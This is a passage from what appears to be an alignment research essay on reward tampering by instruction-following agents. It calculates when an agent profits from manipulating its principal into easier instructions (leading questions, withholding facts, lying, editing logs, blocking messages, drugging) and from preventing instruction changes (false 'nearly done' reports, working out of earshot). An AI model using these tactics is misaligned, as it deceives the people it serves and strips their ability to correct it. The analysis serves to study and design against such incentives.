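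Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates the people below, while the user teaches managers how to evaluate and gives instructions to the chief executive. If the chief executive's bonus depends on how fully the company carries out those instructions, the chief executive has a reason to argue for modest targets. Even if evaluation were flawless at every level, the user would still end up with a company that reliably does very little. To guard against this, somebody would have to help the user choose the target as well as check the result.

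Instructions and verdicts enter the reward process in the same place, and an agent has the same kind of motive to influence either. But they need different safeguards, and calling both "feedback" tends to hide that difference.

### What an easier instruction is worth

The example of the expert and the fool becomes one about instructions if we replace both with a single principal who starts by saying "diamonds". The agent still has two actions left, and its chance of success is still 0.25 with diamonds and 1 with rocks. It can also use an action to talk to the principal. Suppose for now that this always persuades the principal to say "rocks".

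The totals then match the original. Looking for diamonds twice is worth 0.5 points, and talking and then picking up a rock is worth 1.

The agent earns nothing for picking up rocks unless the principal says "rock". The fool says "rock" to everybody, but here the agent has to change the principal's mind.

#### A general condition

A visit to the fool always works, and rocks are always there to collect. A principal may refuse, and an agent may fail even at an easy instruction. The condition below allows for both. It extends Everitt and Hutter's example and does not appear in their paper. Let

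- *n* be the number of steps left
- *q* be the chance that an attempt at inducement works
- *h* be the agent's success rate per step at the hard instruction
- *e* be its success rate per step at the easy one

An agent that obeys throughout expects *nh* points. An agent that spends one step on inducement earns nothing during that step. Over the remaining *n* − 1 steps, it works on the easy instruction with probability *q* and on the hard one otherwise, so it expects

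(n − 1)[qe + (1 − q)h]

Subtracting *nh* from this leaves (n − 1)q(e − h) − h. Inducing an easier instruction therefore pays when

(n − 1)q(e − h) > h

The left side is the expected gain over the rest of the episode. The right side is the work the agent gives up while it talks. If *q* and *e* are both 1, the condition is the same as the one for visiting the fool.

Suppose that diamonds are worth 0.25, rocks are worth 1, and the principal gives way only one time in ten. Each step after the attempt then gains the agent 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 on average. With four steps left, counting the attempt itself, the total gain is 0.225, which is less than the 0.25 the agent gives up by making the attempt. With five steps left, the gain is 0.3, so the agent does better on average by trying whenever it has at least five steps left.

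The table gives the smallest number of steps at which a single attempt pays, assuming that the easy instruction always succeeds.

| Success rate at the hard task | Attempt always works | Works 1 time in 10 | Works 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 92 | 902 |

#### Horizon

As with the fool, the agent bears the loss from the attempt only once, so any gap in difficulty combined with any chance of persuasion makes the attempt worthwhile if the horizon is long enough. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and very bad at persuasion will still gain from trying if it expects to work for the same principal for a thousand steps.

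Only the steps during which the new instruction lasts count, so if the principal returns to the original choice after *k* steps, *k* replaces *n* − 1. If each successful attempt at persuasion yields only one easy step, the agent in the diamond example needs a better than one-in-three chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, however long the episode. Principals therefore weaken the incentive considerably if they reconsider their instructions often, without relying on what the agent told them last time.

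#### Persuasiveness

The number of steps an agent needs for inducement to be worthwhile is roughly inversely proportional to its chance of success, so an agent with a tenth of the chance needs about ten times as many steps. Training principals to resist suggestion therefore raises that number, but inducement is still worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

The condition also allows only one attempt. Suppose instead that the agent can keep trying, and that each attempt has the same one-in-ten chance regardless of how the earlier ones went. Its best policy is to go on asking until fewer than five steps remain. In an episode of twenty steps, it can make up to sixteen attempts, and the chance that one of them works is

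1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

Asking repeatedly has an expected total of about 11.3 points, compared with 6.2 for asking once and 5 for looking for diamonds. A real principal would probably grow suspicious by the third request, so the true figure would be lower.

#### The gap in difficulty

If both instructions are equally hard, *e* − *h* is zero and no horizon is long enough to make the attempt worthwhile. A larger gap raises the gain from each later step. The success rate at the hard task also appears on the right side of the condition, as what the agent loses by using a step to talk. An agent that is bad at the hard task therefore loses little by talking. If the principal has asked for something the agent can't do at all, the agent loses nothing by the attempt and gains from it if at least one step remains afterward.

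An agent that improves only at the work has less reason to induce easy instructions. But a generally more capable agent may also be more persuasive, which gives it more reason to induce them. For example, if the success rate with diamonds doubles to 0.5 while the chance of persuading the principal rises from 0.1 to 0.5, inducement becomes worthwhile from four steps instead of five.

#### The cost of trying

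The assumption that an attempt takes a whole step suits a grid better than a conversation. The household robot can mention the oven while sweeping the floor. If talking takes no time away from work, the right side of the condition is zero, and any chance of getting an easier instruction is worth taking. An assistant that communicates with its principal all day is probably closer to this case than to the grid.

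Penalties work in the other direction, and their form matters. A fixed fine for each attempt that the principal detects adds a constant to the right side, so a longer horizon eventually outweighs it. Dismissal is different because it costs the agent all its future reward. If an attempt leads to dismissal with probability *d*, then, however long the horizon, the attempt can pay only if

(1 − d)[h + q(e − h)] > h

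With the figures from the diamond example and a one-in-ten chance of persuasion, the attempt is never worthwhile once *d* is above about 0.23. That threshold is easy to reach if people can recognise an attempt, but a harmless-sounding remark about the oven gives them little evidence of one.

This analysis assumes an agent that plans perfectly and cares only about its total reward. It shows how large the incentive would be for such an agent, but not whether any existing system has discovered it.

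### An earlier agent that wants easier values

The idea that an agent may steer people towards a standard it can easily meet is older than the taxonomies of reward tampering. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong asked when an agent that learns its values from people would try to manipulate what it learns. Leike and colleagues later cited that paper for reward tampering in which an agent interferes with the feedback for its reward model.

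Armstrong's agent is unsure which of several utility functions is the correct one. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each possible world *w*, and C(*u*) stands for the fact that *u* is correct. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

where the probabilities also take account of everything it has seen so far. The agent thus scores each world by the values that would be correct *in that world*. "Correct" carries no philosophical weight here. Armstrong explains that a moral fact is simply one that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its morality. The programming can therefore make a person's answer decisive, even if that person had no settled view before answering.

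This makes the formula easy to apply to instructions. Let C(*u*) mean that the principal has given the instruction *u*, and let *u*(*w*) be 1 if the agent fulfils *u* in the world *w* and 0 otherwise. The formula then becomes the sum behind Yudkowsky's remark about easier instructions.

#### Cake or death

In Armstrong's running example, an agent is evenly divided between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask a person which is right, and will fully accept the answer.

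Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly divided between cake and death, cause three deaths, and count each at half value, for a score of 1.5. It therefore prefers not to ask. In a footnote, Armstrong likens this to plausible deniability.

Suppose the difficulty is reversed, so that the agent can make three cakes or cause one death. If it asks and hears "cake", it scores 3. If it doesn't ask, it bakes the same three cakes but counts each at half value, so it scores 1.5. The outcome is the same, but the agent has doubled its score by getting somebody to approve what it finds easy. Armstrong writes that such an agent would scheme to get the confirmation and would willingly sacrifice some utility for it, much as the agent in the grid gives up a step to talk to its principal.

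The unwillingness to ask also matters for instructions. If a principal says only "bring me something from the grid", either object will earn a point. An agent that suspects the principal means diamonds has a reason not to check. It gets an easy instruction by saying nothing and leaving the vague one unclarified.

Armstrong also describes how a capable agent might manipulate the answers it gets. It could choose whom to ask, wait until that person was tired, or ask an ambiguous or leading question. It could also exploit cases like the trolley problem, in which people respond differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two choices are formally much alike. The agent could ask about whichever version gives the example it wants to generalise from. More extreme methods include bribes, threats and taking over the communication channel. All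 of these methods except taking over the channel would work just as well for an agent trying to get a particular instruction.

#### Steering that averages conceal

One might hope to detect this behaviour by checking whether the agent pushes people in a particular direction. Armstrong first considers a rule of this kind, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function, the agent's actions must not change the average probability it expects to assign to that function in the future. The agent may still learn a great deal, as long as it can't predict which way its probabilities will shift.

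The rule is too weak, as a counterexample about easiness shows. Suppose that the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easy one, but will find out before it acts. Its expected score is 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the moral option is the hard one, its expected score falls to 1. If the source says that the moral option is the easy one, the score rises to 3, and Armstrong writes that an agent expecting this message would be "desperate to ask". But cake and death remain equally likely to be the moral option throughout, so the agent never violates the rule.

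The same thing can happen with instructions. Suppose that in a grid, rocks are easy to reach on half the days and diamonds on the other half. Left alone, the principal asks for each equally often, regardless of which is easy. An agent that always induces the easier request will also be asked for rocks on half the days, so the overall proportions won't reveal the steering. It shows up only when one looks separately at the days on which rocks were easy.

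Armstrong's stronger rule makes this correction. For any fact *h*, which is a different use of the letter from the success rate above, he requires

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

for every utility function *u* and every action *a*. Even given that rocks are easy today, nothing the agent does may change how likely it expects "rocks" to be the standard. He concedes that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies the rule, and in the second half of the paper he turns to a different design, one that is indifferent to changes in its values.

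He also wonders whether the rule is too strong to be useful, and for instructions it clearly is. Let *h* be the fact that the oven is already clean. The householder will probably ask the robot to clean the oven if it keeps quiet, but will ask for something else if it says the oven is clean. Telling the householder therefore changes the likely instruction given *h*, so the rule forbids it, even though a householder would want to know.

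## When influence on an instruction counts as tampering

When a household robot finishes a job, it changes what the householder asks for next, since nobody asks it to clean an oven that is already clean. It also changes the next instruction when it reports a fault, suggests a better order of work or asks what the householder means by "tidy". A robot that did none of these things would be of little use, so an action isn't tampering merely because it affects the agent's reward by changing the instruction.

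Everitt and Hutter come close to relying on the path alone in their 2019 paper, where they define a tampering incentive as an incentive to control something the agent can influence. If we applied that definition to every node in their diagrams, pushing a diamond into the goal area would be tampering, because the agent controls the diamond's position to get reward. They clearly mean it only for things that designers want the agent to leave alone, such as the value of a rock. Instructions are harder to classify, because the principal wants the agent to affect them in some ways and not in others.

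### Ten ways to change an instruction

Suppose that the robot finds the oven hard and the counter easy, and that the householder decides each day what needs doing. The designers rely on four conditions:

- instructions reach the robot's scoring program as the householder gave them
- what the robot tells the householder is true
- the robot mentions facts that bear on which job to choose
- the robot doesn't impair or bypass the householder's judgment

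In the table, H₂ is the householder's state of mind at step 2, meaning what they know, what they want and how well they can judge. L₂ is the log from which the scoring program reads the current instruction. The leading question closely follows the suggestive question in the 2019 paper. The other classes come from applying the two versions' definitions to new cases.

| What the robot does | Path to reward | 2019 class | 2021 class | Does a condition fail? |
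|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "The hob or the oven?" after a vague order | A₁ → I₂ → R₂, and A₁ → I₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ | None | None | No |
| Says truthfully that it can't reach the back of the oven | A₁ → H₂ → I₂ → R₂ | None | None | No |
| Asks "Isn't the counter the real problem?" | A₁ → H₂ → I₂ → R₂ | Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering | Depends on how hard it pushes |
| Notices grease in the oven and keeps quiet | A₁ → H₂ → I₂ → R₂ | Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering | Yes, because the designers expect it to report |
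| Says falsely that it has cleaned the oven | A₁ → H₂ → R₂, and A₁ → H₂ → I₃ → R₃ | Input tampering and feedback tampering | Input tampering and reward function tampering | Yes |
| Changes "oven" to "counter" in the log | A₁ → L₂ → R₂ | Feedback tampering or reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | Yes |
| Blocks the message "do the oven instead" | A₁ → L₂ → R₂ | Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering | Yes |
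| Drugs the householder | A₁ → H₂ → I₂ → R₂ | Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering | Yes |
| Fits an oven liner, so that the next request is to change the liner | A₁ → S₂ → H₂ → I₂ → R₂ | None | None | No |
| Keeps asking for small jobs such as straightening cushions | A₁ → H₂ → I₂, I₃, … → R₂, R₃, … | Gaming or feedback tampering | Gaming or reward function tampering | None of the four |

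The path A₁ → H₂ → I₂ → R₂ is the same for honest advice, the leading question, silence and the drug. Adding detail to the arrows wouldn't distinguish these cases, because they differ in how the robot affects the householder's mind, and an arrow shows only that it has an effect.

The clarifying question also has an effect through the robot's own later work, since the answer helps it do the right job. A robot can still slant the wording by asking "Do you mean the hob?" when the hob is easier than the oven. One way to check for this is to imagine that the oven were easier. A slanting robot would then ask "Do you mean the oven?", while a neutral one would keep the same wording. The check doesn't work for advice about feasibility, which should change with the difficulty of the job.

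Feasibility is usually a matter of degree. If the robot succeeds with the oven on one evening in four, it can truthfully say "I usually fail at this", though not "I can't". But the true statement omits that, if its attempts are independent, the robot has about a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five evenings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Requiring only truth would permit this, so the designers also need the robot to mention relevant facts.

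Silence counts as tampering only because of that extra condition. Without it, nobody was relying on the robot to speak. The agent that walks around the user in the 2021 grid is a close parallel.

The 2019 paper directly supports treating a blocked message as tampering. Its introduction mentions an agent that prevents the user from giving feedback while it continues to exploit a badly specified reward function. Strictly, a robot that blocks a message or edits the log arranges for an easy instruction to be in force but does not *induce* one, because the householder never issues it.

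The oven liner shows the opposite mismatch. The robot may have fitted it solely because changing a liner is an easy way to earn points, in which case it has induced an easy instruction. Yet it hasn't lied or interfered with the householder's judgment, and the householder has a cleaner oven. Some inducement is therefore not tampering, and the robot's motive doesn't determine whether it is. The formal version of the 2021 definition couldn't take the motive into account anyway, because its state-action pairs include what the agent does in a situation but not why. Ignoring the motive seems right for the liner, since a robot with purer motives would have helped the householder in the same way.

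Remarks are harder to rule out by state-action pair. Asking "Would the counter do?" is sensible when the oven cleaner has run out, and a state-action pair can capture that because the empty bottle is part of the state. But one such remark may be harmless where fifty over a month would wear the householder down, and designers can exclude the fiftieth only if the state includes a record of the previous forty-nine.

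### Cases that fit two classes

When the robot falsely claims to have cleaned the oven, it distorts both the householder's judgment of that job and their choice of the next one. The householder gives it credit for the oven and, believing the oven is clean, asks for something else.

The robot gains more from the lie's effect on later instructions than from the false credit for the oven. Suppose five steps remain, and the robot earns a point for each success. It succeeds with the oven one time in four and with the counter every time. Honest work on the oven is worth 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points. If the robot spends one step on the lie, and the householder then asks only for the counter, it gets 1 point for the oven and 4 for the counter. Belief-based rewards, which give credit only for what the robot believes it has done, would remove the point for the oven because the robot knows it is dirty. The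 robot would still get 4 points for the counter, so the gain from lying would fall only from 3.75 points to 2.75. A designer who classified the lie as input tampering and applied the remedy for that class would remove only the smaller part of the gain.

Drugging can also have both effects if the householder judges finished work while still drugged. Editing the log is ambiguous only in the 2019 scheme, for the same reason as the forged update from the manufacturer. How the edit is classified matters little, since the designers would protect the file either way.

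Cases where the robot prompts many small requests are harder to classify. Suppose the robot has succeeded at one job and failed at another. If it then persuades the householder to ask it eight times to straighten cushions, and succeeds each time, its success rate rises from one half to nine tenths. Its total number of successes rises too, although only the cushions have improved. The designers could fix this by giving more credit for harder jobs, which suggests that the reward rule is at fault and the robot is gaming it, although the robot would then gain by making jobs look hard. But the robot gets these instructions by influencing the householder, which suggests feedback tampering.

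The robot asks openly, says nothing false and accepts a refusal, so it satisfies all four conditions. The householder may even like straight cushions. But the 2021 definition also covers assumptions that designers never wrote down, and they may have assumed that the number of requests would reflect the householder's needs. Somebody has to decide afterwards whether the designers assumed this.

### Making people easier to please

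Research on recommender systems has explored a similar problem in depth. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe a system that may manipulate its users' opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later, which they call user tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes thirty political recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They represent the user's opinions as three numbers, the chances of clicking on an article from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies of polarization but describe it as greatly simplified.

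Showing the strong left user an opposing article loses the recommender about 0.3 of a click, because the user would have been more likely to click on a left-wing one. If ten such articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, the recommender would lose 3 clicks on them and gain 0.35 on each of the other twenty recommendations, for a total of 7. The recommender, a standard Q-learning agent that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth, found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the episode to find out their leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing articles despite the low chance of a click, and later got more clicks because of the polarization. It exploited every type of user except the centrist, probably because a centrist has no opposing side in this simulation.

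The experiment shows that a learner will find the strategy when it exists and increases reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into the simulation and chose an algorithm that provably converges on the best policy, so the result is weak evidence about how often a commercial recommender would do the same.

#### Testing an agent against an imaginary one

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering, one for the opportunity and one for the act. Tampering is "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal of affecting the user's preferences. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one state, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if the system's actions had no effect on the user's later preferences.

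The second definition looks promising for instructions because it compares what an agent does with a definite alternative, but it would count asking a clarifying question or reporting that the oven is clean as exploitation. Applied to instructions, it might say that an agent exploits its influence if it acts differently from an agent trained where nothing it did could change the next instruction. An agent trained that way would never ask the question, since asking couldn't affect the answer, and would have no reason to make the report.

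A narrower version would cut only the link between the agent's actions and what the principal *wants*, leaving the agent free to affect what the principal knows. This would allow clarifying questions and honest reports, but also the false report. Lying about the oven changes what the householder believes, not what they want, so the robot would tell the same lie in the imaginary world. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoid the issue by using "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which is workable for a system that only counts clicks. For instructions, we need to separate beliefs from wants, and then also distinguish good ways of changing a belief from bad ones.

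#### Whether the person belongs to the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as "transition tampering" rather than reward tampering. The recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that counts clicks, and the user is part of the environment, so a system that changes the user's opinions changes how the environment responds to its actions. They argue that most remedies for reward function tampering therefore don't carry over to user tampering.

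The same argument could apply to the household robot, which earns one point per job under a fixed rule. Whether it does depends on whether the reward can vary while the outcome stays the same. A click earns one point whatever the user's political opinions, which affect only how likely the click is. But a clean counter beside a dirty oven earns the robot a point if the instruction was "wipe the counter" and nothing if it was "clean the oven". Because the instruction changes the reward for the same kitchen, it belongs on the reward side.

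The robot might also change what the householder wants, by gradually convincing them that kitchens look better with a little grime. The request for a light wipe would then be as sincere as a request for rocks from someone who believes in their reward in the afterlife. In Everitt and Hutter's model, feedback is about an intended reward function that the agent cannot alter, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the corresponding quantity in their own model changes with the agent's recommendations. By changing the householder's wants, the robot has both tampered with the environment and obtained an easier standard. The definitions of feedback tampering explain only why the easier standard benefits the robot.

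### What counts as manipulating a principal

One of the four conditions concerns the householder's judgment and sounds like a rule against manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. None of these features cleanly separates the cases in the table.

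Almost every row involves an incentive, including the honest cases. Intent does help exclude accidents, such as a robot that knocks the householder's phone into the sink and misses an order. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law might define AI manipulation, lists four signs that a system is taking an action to bring about an outcome: it had alternatives, it can recognize the outcome, it predicts that the action will cause the outcome, and it benefits from the outcome. The robot with the oven liner meets all four, but so does a robot that truthfully reports a fault and expects an easier job as a result.

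Covertness is more useful. Carroll and colleagues define it as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They suggest that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The leading question is covert if the householder doesn't realise that the robot has an interest in the answer. It would be much less covert if the robot added, "I'd find the counter easier, by the way."

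The four conditions do not rule out coercion. Suppose the robot truthfully announces that it will either wipe the counter or do nothing. The householder fully understands this and says "counter". The robot has concealed nothing and has not impaired the householder's judgment, but it has left only one option worth choosing. Any sensible designer would want to exclude this, and would need a further condition to do so.

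Harm is also hard to judge. Carroll and colleagues point out that making organ donation the default raises registrations because people tend to keep the default, and that many would call this a beneficial manipulation. A robot might similarly present a daily list with "wipe the counter" already ticked. Whether this harms the householder depends on what they would otherwise have ticked and whether they cared about a clean oven.

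*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and contrasts it with persuasion through reasons a person can consciously evaluate. Drugging and a well-aimed leading question fit this description. Silence about the grease fits less well, because the householder reasons soundly and only lacks a fact. The edited log doesn't fit at all, because the robot never influences anybody. Some tampering with instructions therefore falls outside this definition, and a ban on manipulating people would not cover it.

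Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, which would avoid these distinctions. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't try. They add that people can meaningfully consent to such influence. A principal who asks the agent, "What do you think I should have you do next?" also consents to it.

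### Baselines for legitimate influence

Words like "harm", "steer" and "distort" imply a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The simplest comparison is with the instruction the principal first had in mind, but this makes any change suspect, including one the principal makes for good reasons of their own.

A better baseline is the instruction the principal would have given if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the householder would ask the robot to clean the oven with probability 0.8 if the robot stayed quiet. After an honest report that the oven is already clean, the probability falls to 0.1, a shift of 0.7. After the question "Isn't the counter the real problem?", it falls to 0.6, a shift of 0.2. If we judged tampering by the size of the shift, the honest report would be more than three times as bad as the leading question, and silence would always be innocent because it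 is the baseline.

This baseline also includes the effects of what other people do. If a salesman has wrongly told the householder that ovens clean themselves, the householder would never ask the robot to clean the oven, and the robot would move the instruction away from its "natural" value by correcting the mistake.

It isn't clear what it means for the agent to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem for recommenders, where the absence of the system might mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. For the robot, it could mean a silent robot, a different robot or a householder who does the mopping. They also observe that people's opinions might drift towards extremes without any recommender, so a designer who takes that drift as the standard has made an unstated value judgment. One of Everitt and Hutter's agent designs uses a reference policy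 that they assume to be safe, which moves the difficulty to choosing that policy.

#### Whether the instruction still depends on the principal

An idea from the study of corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them, avoids some of these problems. It looks at whether the instruction still depends on what the principal wants. Suppose that half of all principals value only diamonds and half value only rocks, and that the agent gets a diamond one time in four and a rock every time. Let *v* be the values of the person concerned, and let *v′* be the values of somebody picked at random from all principals. The measure is

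E[v(outcome if *v* gives the instruction)] − E[v(outcome if *v′* gives it)]

If people ask for what they want, the diamond-lovers score 0.25 on average and the rock-lovers score 1, so the mean is 0.625. If a random person gives the instruction instead, it matches each person's wishes half the time, and the mean is 0.3125. The difference is also 0.3125. If the agent gets everybody to say "rocks", the difference is zero, because the instruction is the same whoever gives it.

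The measure distinguishes honest advice from a lie. Suppose the agent says that there are no diamonds left, and the diamond-lovers drop their request. If the agent is lying, the difference falls from 0.3125 to 0.25. If the diamonds really have run out, the difference is 0.25 whether or not the agent mentions it, so the advice causes no reduction.

But the calculation takes people's values as given. If an agent made everyone sincerely fond of rocks, each principal would still be asking for exactly what they wanted. Ruling that out would require a penalty for changing values, measured against what those values would otherwise have become. The baseline problem is harder here, because a long talk about philosophy can also change what a person values, and many people would be glad to have it.

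#### Informed choices and prior consent

Another baseline, the instruction the principal would give if they knew the relevant facts, sorts the cases in the table better than the others do. An informed householder would respond to the clean oven, the unreachable corner and the new liner much as the real one does. They would not have asked for the counter after the false report, or after the robot's silence about the grease. But the relevant facts may not determine a single instruction. "Oven cleaner gives off fumes" and "a greasy oven can catch fire" may both be true, and the householder's choice could depend on which they hear first. The robot would also have to predict what an informed householder would say, which requires a good understanding of what they want.

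The principal could settle some of this in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. A householder could tell the robot to make no more than two suggestions a week, which would deal with the cushions. Later approval is weaker evidence, because a householder whom the robot has persuaded to accept grime will approve. A limit set in advance is also an instruction, so a robot that benefits from making suggestions has a reason to argue for a generous one.

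### Who sets the conditions

The 2021 definition uses the designers' conditions. This makes no difference in a grid with one user, but a household robot's designers work for a manufacturer, while the person instructing it is a customer. The manufacturer might like the robot to ask for small jobs all day, since a busy robot looks useful. The customer might find this exhausting, even though nothing has gone wrong by the manufacturer's conditions. Carroll and colleagues describe the same conflict of interest between platforms and users who would prefer to use them less.

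If the principal's conditions applied instead, the verdict in the cushion case would vary from house to house, which seems acceptable. The disadvantage is that the robot could influence those conditions by talking to the principal. The manufacturer's conditions are harder for the robot to influence, but they protect the householder only as much as the manufacturer chooses.

With either choice, someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before classifying anything. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid "proper" goal updates or shutdown, and "proper" has the same role there as "intended" has for Everitt and Hutter. Neither definition can be used to work out what is proper, because both need that as an input.

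How much this matters depends on the case. For the log and the blocked message, an engineer can test the condition by comparing the words the householder sent with the words the scoring program read. The condition is nearly as clear for lies, although someone has to check the robot's claim about the oven. Engineers have no comparable check for leading questions, silence, repeated requests or gradually getting the householder to like grime. A rule that "the robot must not steer the householder improperly" would not help, because it doesn't define which steering is improper.

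## Agents that pursue the current instruction

A designer who can't specify which remarks are improper could try to remove the agent's reason for making them. Everitt and Hutter prefer this kind of remedy because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most locks and encryption. They look for objectives under which the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

These objectives were designed for agents that maximize reward and have one fixed task to learn. An agent that follows instructions has no such task. If a householder asks a robot to clean the oven on Monday and the counter on Tuesday, neither request is a more accurate version of the other. Defining the fixed task as "do what the householder asks" doesn't settle how the robot should weigh its current job against jobs it might get later.

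### Two ways to score obedience

Let I_k be the instruction in force at step *k*, and let R(S_k, I_k) be the score for the state of the world at that step, judged by that instruction. At step *t*, an agent with a total-success objective picks the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(S_k, I_k)

where the sum runs from step *t* to the end of the episode. An agent with a current-instruction objective picks the plan with the highest expected value of

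Σ R(S_k, I_t)

The formulas for the two agents differ only in a subscript. The first agent judges each future step by the instruction that will be in force at that step, while the second judges every future step by the instruction in force now.

Suppose the principal says "diamonds" at step 1 and "rocks" from step 2 onwards, and a rock lies in the goal area from step 2 to step 5. When planning at step 1, the total-success agent counts this as four points and the current-instruction agent counts it as none. Persuading the principal to ask for rocks, which was worth 1 point compared with 0.5 for honest work, is now worth nothing to a current-instruction agent that foresees it will fetch rocks afterwards.

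People who ask for an agent that follows instructions probably don't have either formula in mind. They expect it to do its current job, change jobs when told to, and not care whether it is told to. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this idea for a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to make people use it or stop them from using it. An instruction is a switch of this kind with more than two positions. The total-success agent fails because it has a reason to cause a switch to an easy instruction.

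### Planning with the present standard

Everitt and Hutter call the general design current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their reward. These agents judge simulated futures by their current reward function, as in the remedy for the easy problem of wireheading.

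This requires what Everitt and Hutter call query access, which means the agent can find out what reward a state would earn without visiting it. Query access is easy to provide when a program computes the reward from a description the agent can supply. But the household robot's points come from the householder, who can't be run like a program on imagined kitchens. The designers would need a program that scores how well an imagined kitchen matches the instruction "clean the oven", and the robot would then be optimizing for that program's output instead of the householder's judgment.

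An agent that pursues the current instruction may have to undo its own work when the instruction changes. If the principal says "rocks" for ten steps and then "diamonds", the agent may fill the goal area with rocks and later have to carry them out to make room. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways of handling it. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its objective may change, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will pursue its current objective to the end.

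### An agent that holds on to its instruction

The TI-considering agent plans backwards. It starts from the last step, works out what it would do there under every possible instruction, and uses the answers to plan the step before, until it reaches the present. It can therefore see that if the instruction changes to "rocks", its later self will fetch rocks, and that this is worth nothing by the standard of "diamonds". The relevant path is

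A₁ → I₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where R₃ is the reward as the agent judges it at step 1. This path runs through the agent's own later action, which would normally mean that the agent had only a motive to be better informed. But at step 2 the agent may be serving a different objective, so Everitt and Hutter draw it as a different agent, and the first agent has a reason to control what the second one is told.

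In the 2019 paper, the expert and the fool from the earlier example chase the agent to give it their answers. A TI-considering agent has a reason to run from both, because either might change what it is collecting, while a total-success agent would run towards the fool.

#### When resistance pays

A simple calculation, which appears in neither version of the paper, shows how strong this motive is. Suppose *n* steps remain and the agent succeeds at its current instruction with probability *h* at each step. After the first step, the principal will replace the instruction with probability *r* unless the agent spends that step preventing it. Prevention always works, and work done under a new instruction does not count toward the old one.

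If the agent just works, it expects *h* from the first step and (1 − r)h from each of the others. If it prevents the change, it expects nothing from the first step and *h* from each of the others. Prevention is better when

(n − 1)h > h + (n − 1)(1 − r)h

which simplifies to

r(n − 1) > 1

If the principal is certain to change the instruction, the agent gains from preventing the change when three or more steps remain. If the chance of a change is one in ten, the agent needs at least twelve remaining steps, and if it is one in a hundred, at least 102.

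The success rate *h* cancels out, so resistance, unlike inducement, doesn't depend on one instruction being easier than the other. An agent that usually fails to get diamonds would still prevent the principal from asking for rocks.

A principal usually has more than one opportunity to change their mind. If there is a chance *r* of a new instruction after every step, the agent that just works expects

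h[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] / r

in total. With *r* at one in ten and six steps left, this is about 4.7*h*, while an agent that blocks all future changes expects 5*h*. Resistance therefore pays from six steps instead of twelve, provided that one step of prevention lasts for the whole episode.

A household robot told to clean the oven could resist a change of instruction in ordinary ways. It could start before the householder has finished speaking, say "nearly done" when it isn't, or work in a room where it can't hear. Another robot might use these same actions to get out of cleaning the oven. A false "nearly done" still breaks the condition that what the robot tells the householder is true, and working out of earshot may break the condition that instructions reach the robot as the householder gave them. Both count as reward function tampering under the 2021 definition, although their effect is to keep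 a hard instruction in force.

### An agent that ignores the change

At each step, a TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its future actions will serve its current instruction, even though they may not. It therefore has no incentive to prevent or cause a new instruction. When the expert and the fool chase it, it keeps fetching diamonds until one of them catches it, and then follows that person's instruction.

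| | Told "diamonds", principal considering "rocks" | Told "rocks", principal considering "diamonds" |
|---|---|---|
| Total-success agent | Encourages the change | May prevent it |
| TI-considering agent | May prevent it | May prevent it |
| TI-ignoring agent | Carries on working | Carries on working |

The total-success agent in the second column has less to lose than the TI-considering one, because it can still gain something from diamonds. With the usual success rates of 1 and 0.25 and a one-in-ten chance of a single change, it needs at least fifteen steps for prevention to be worthwhile, compared with twelve for the TI-considering agent.

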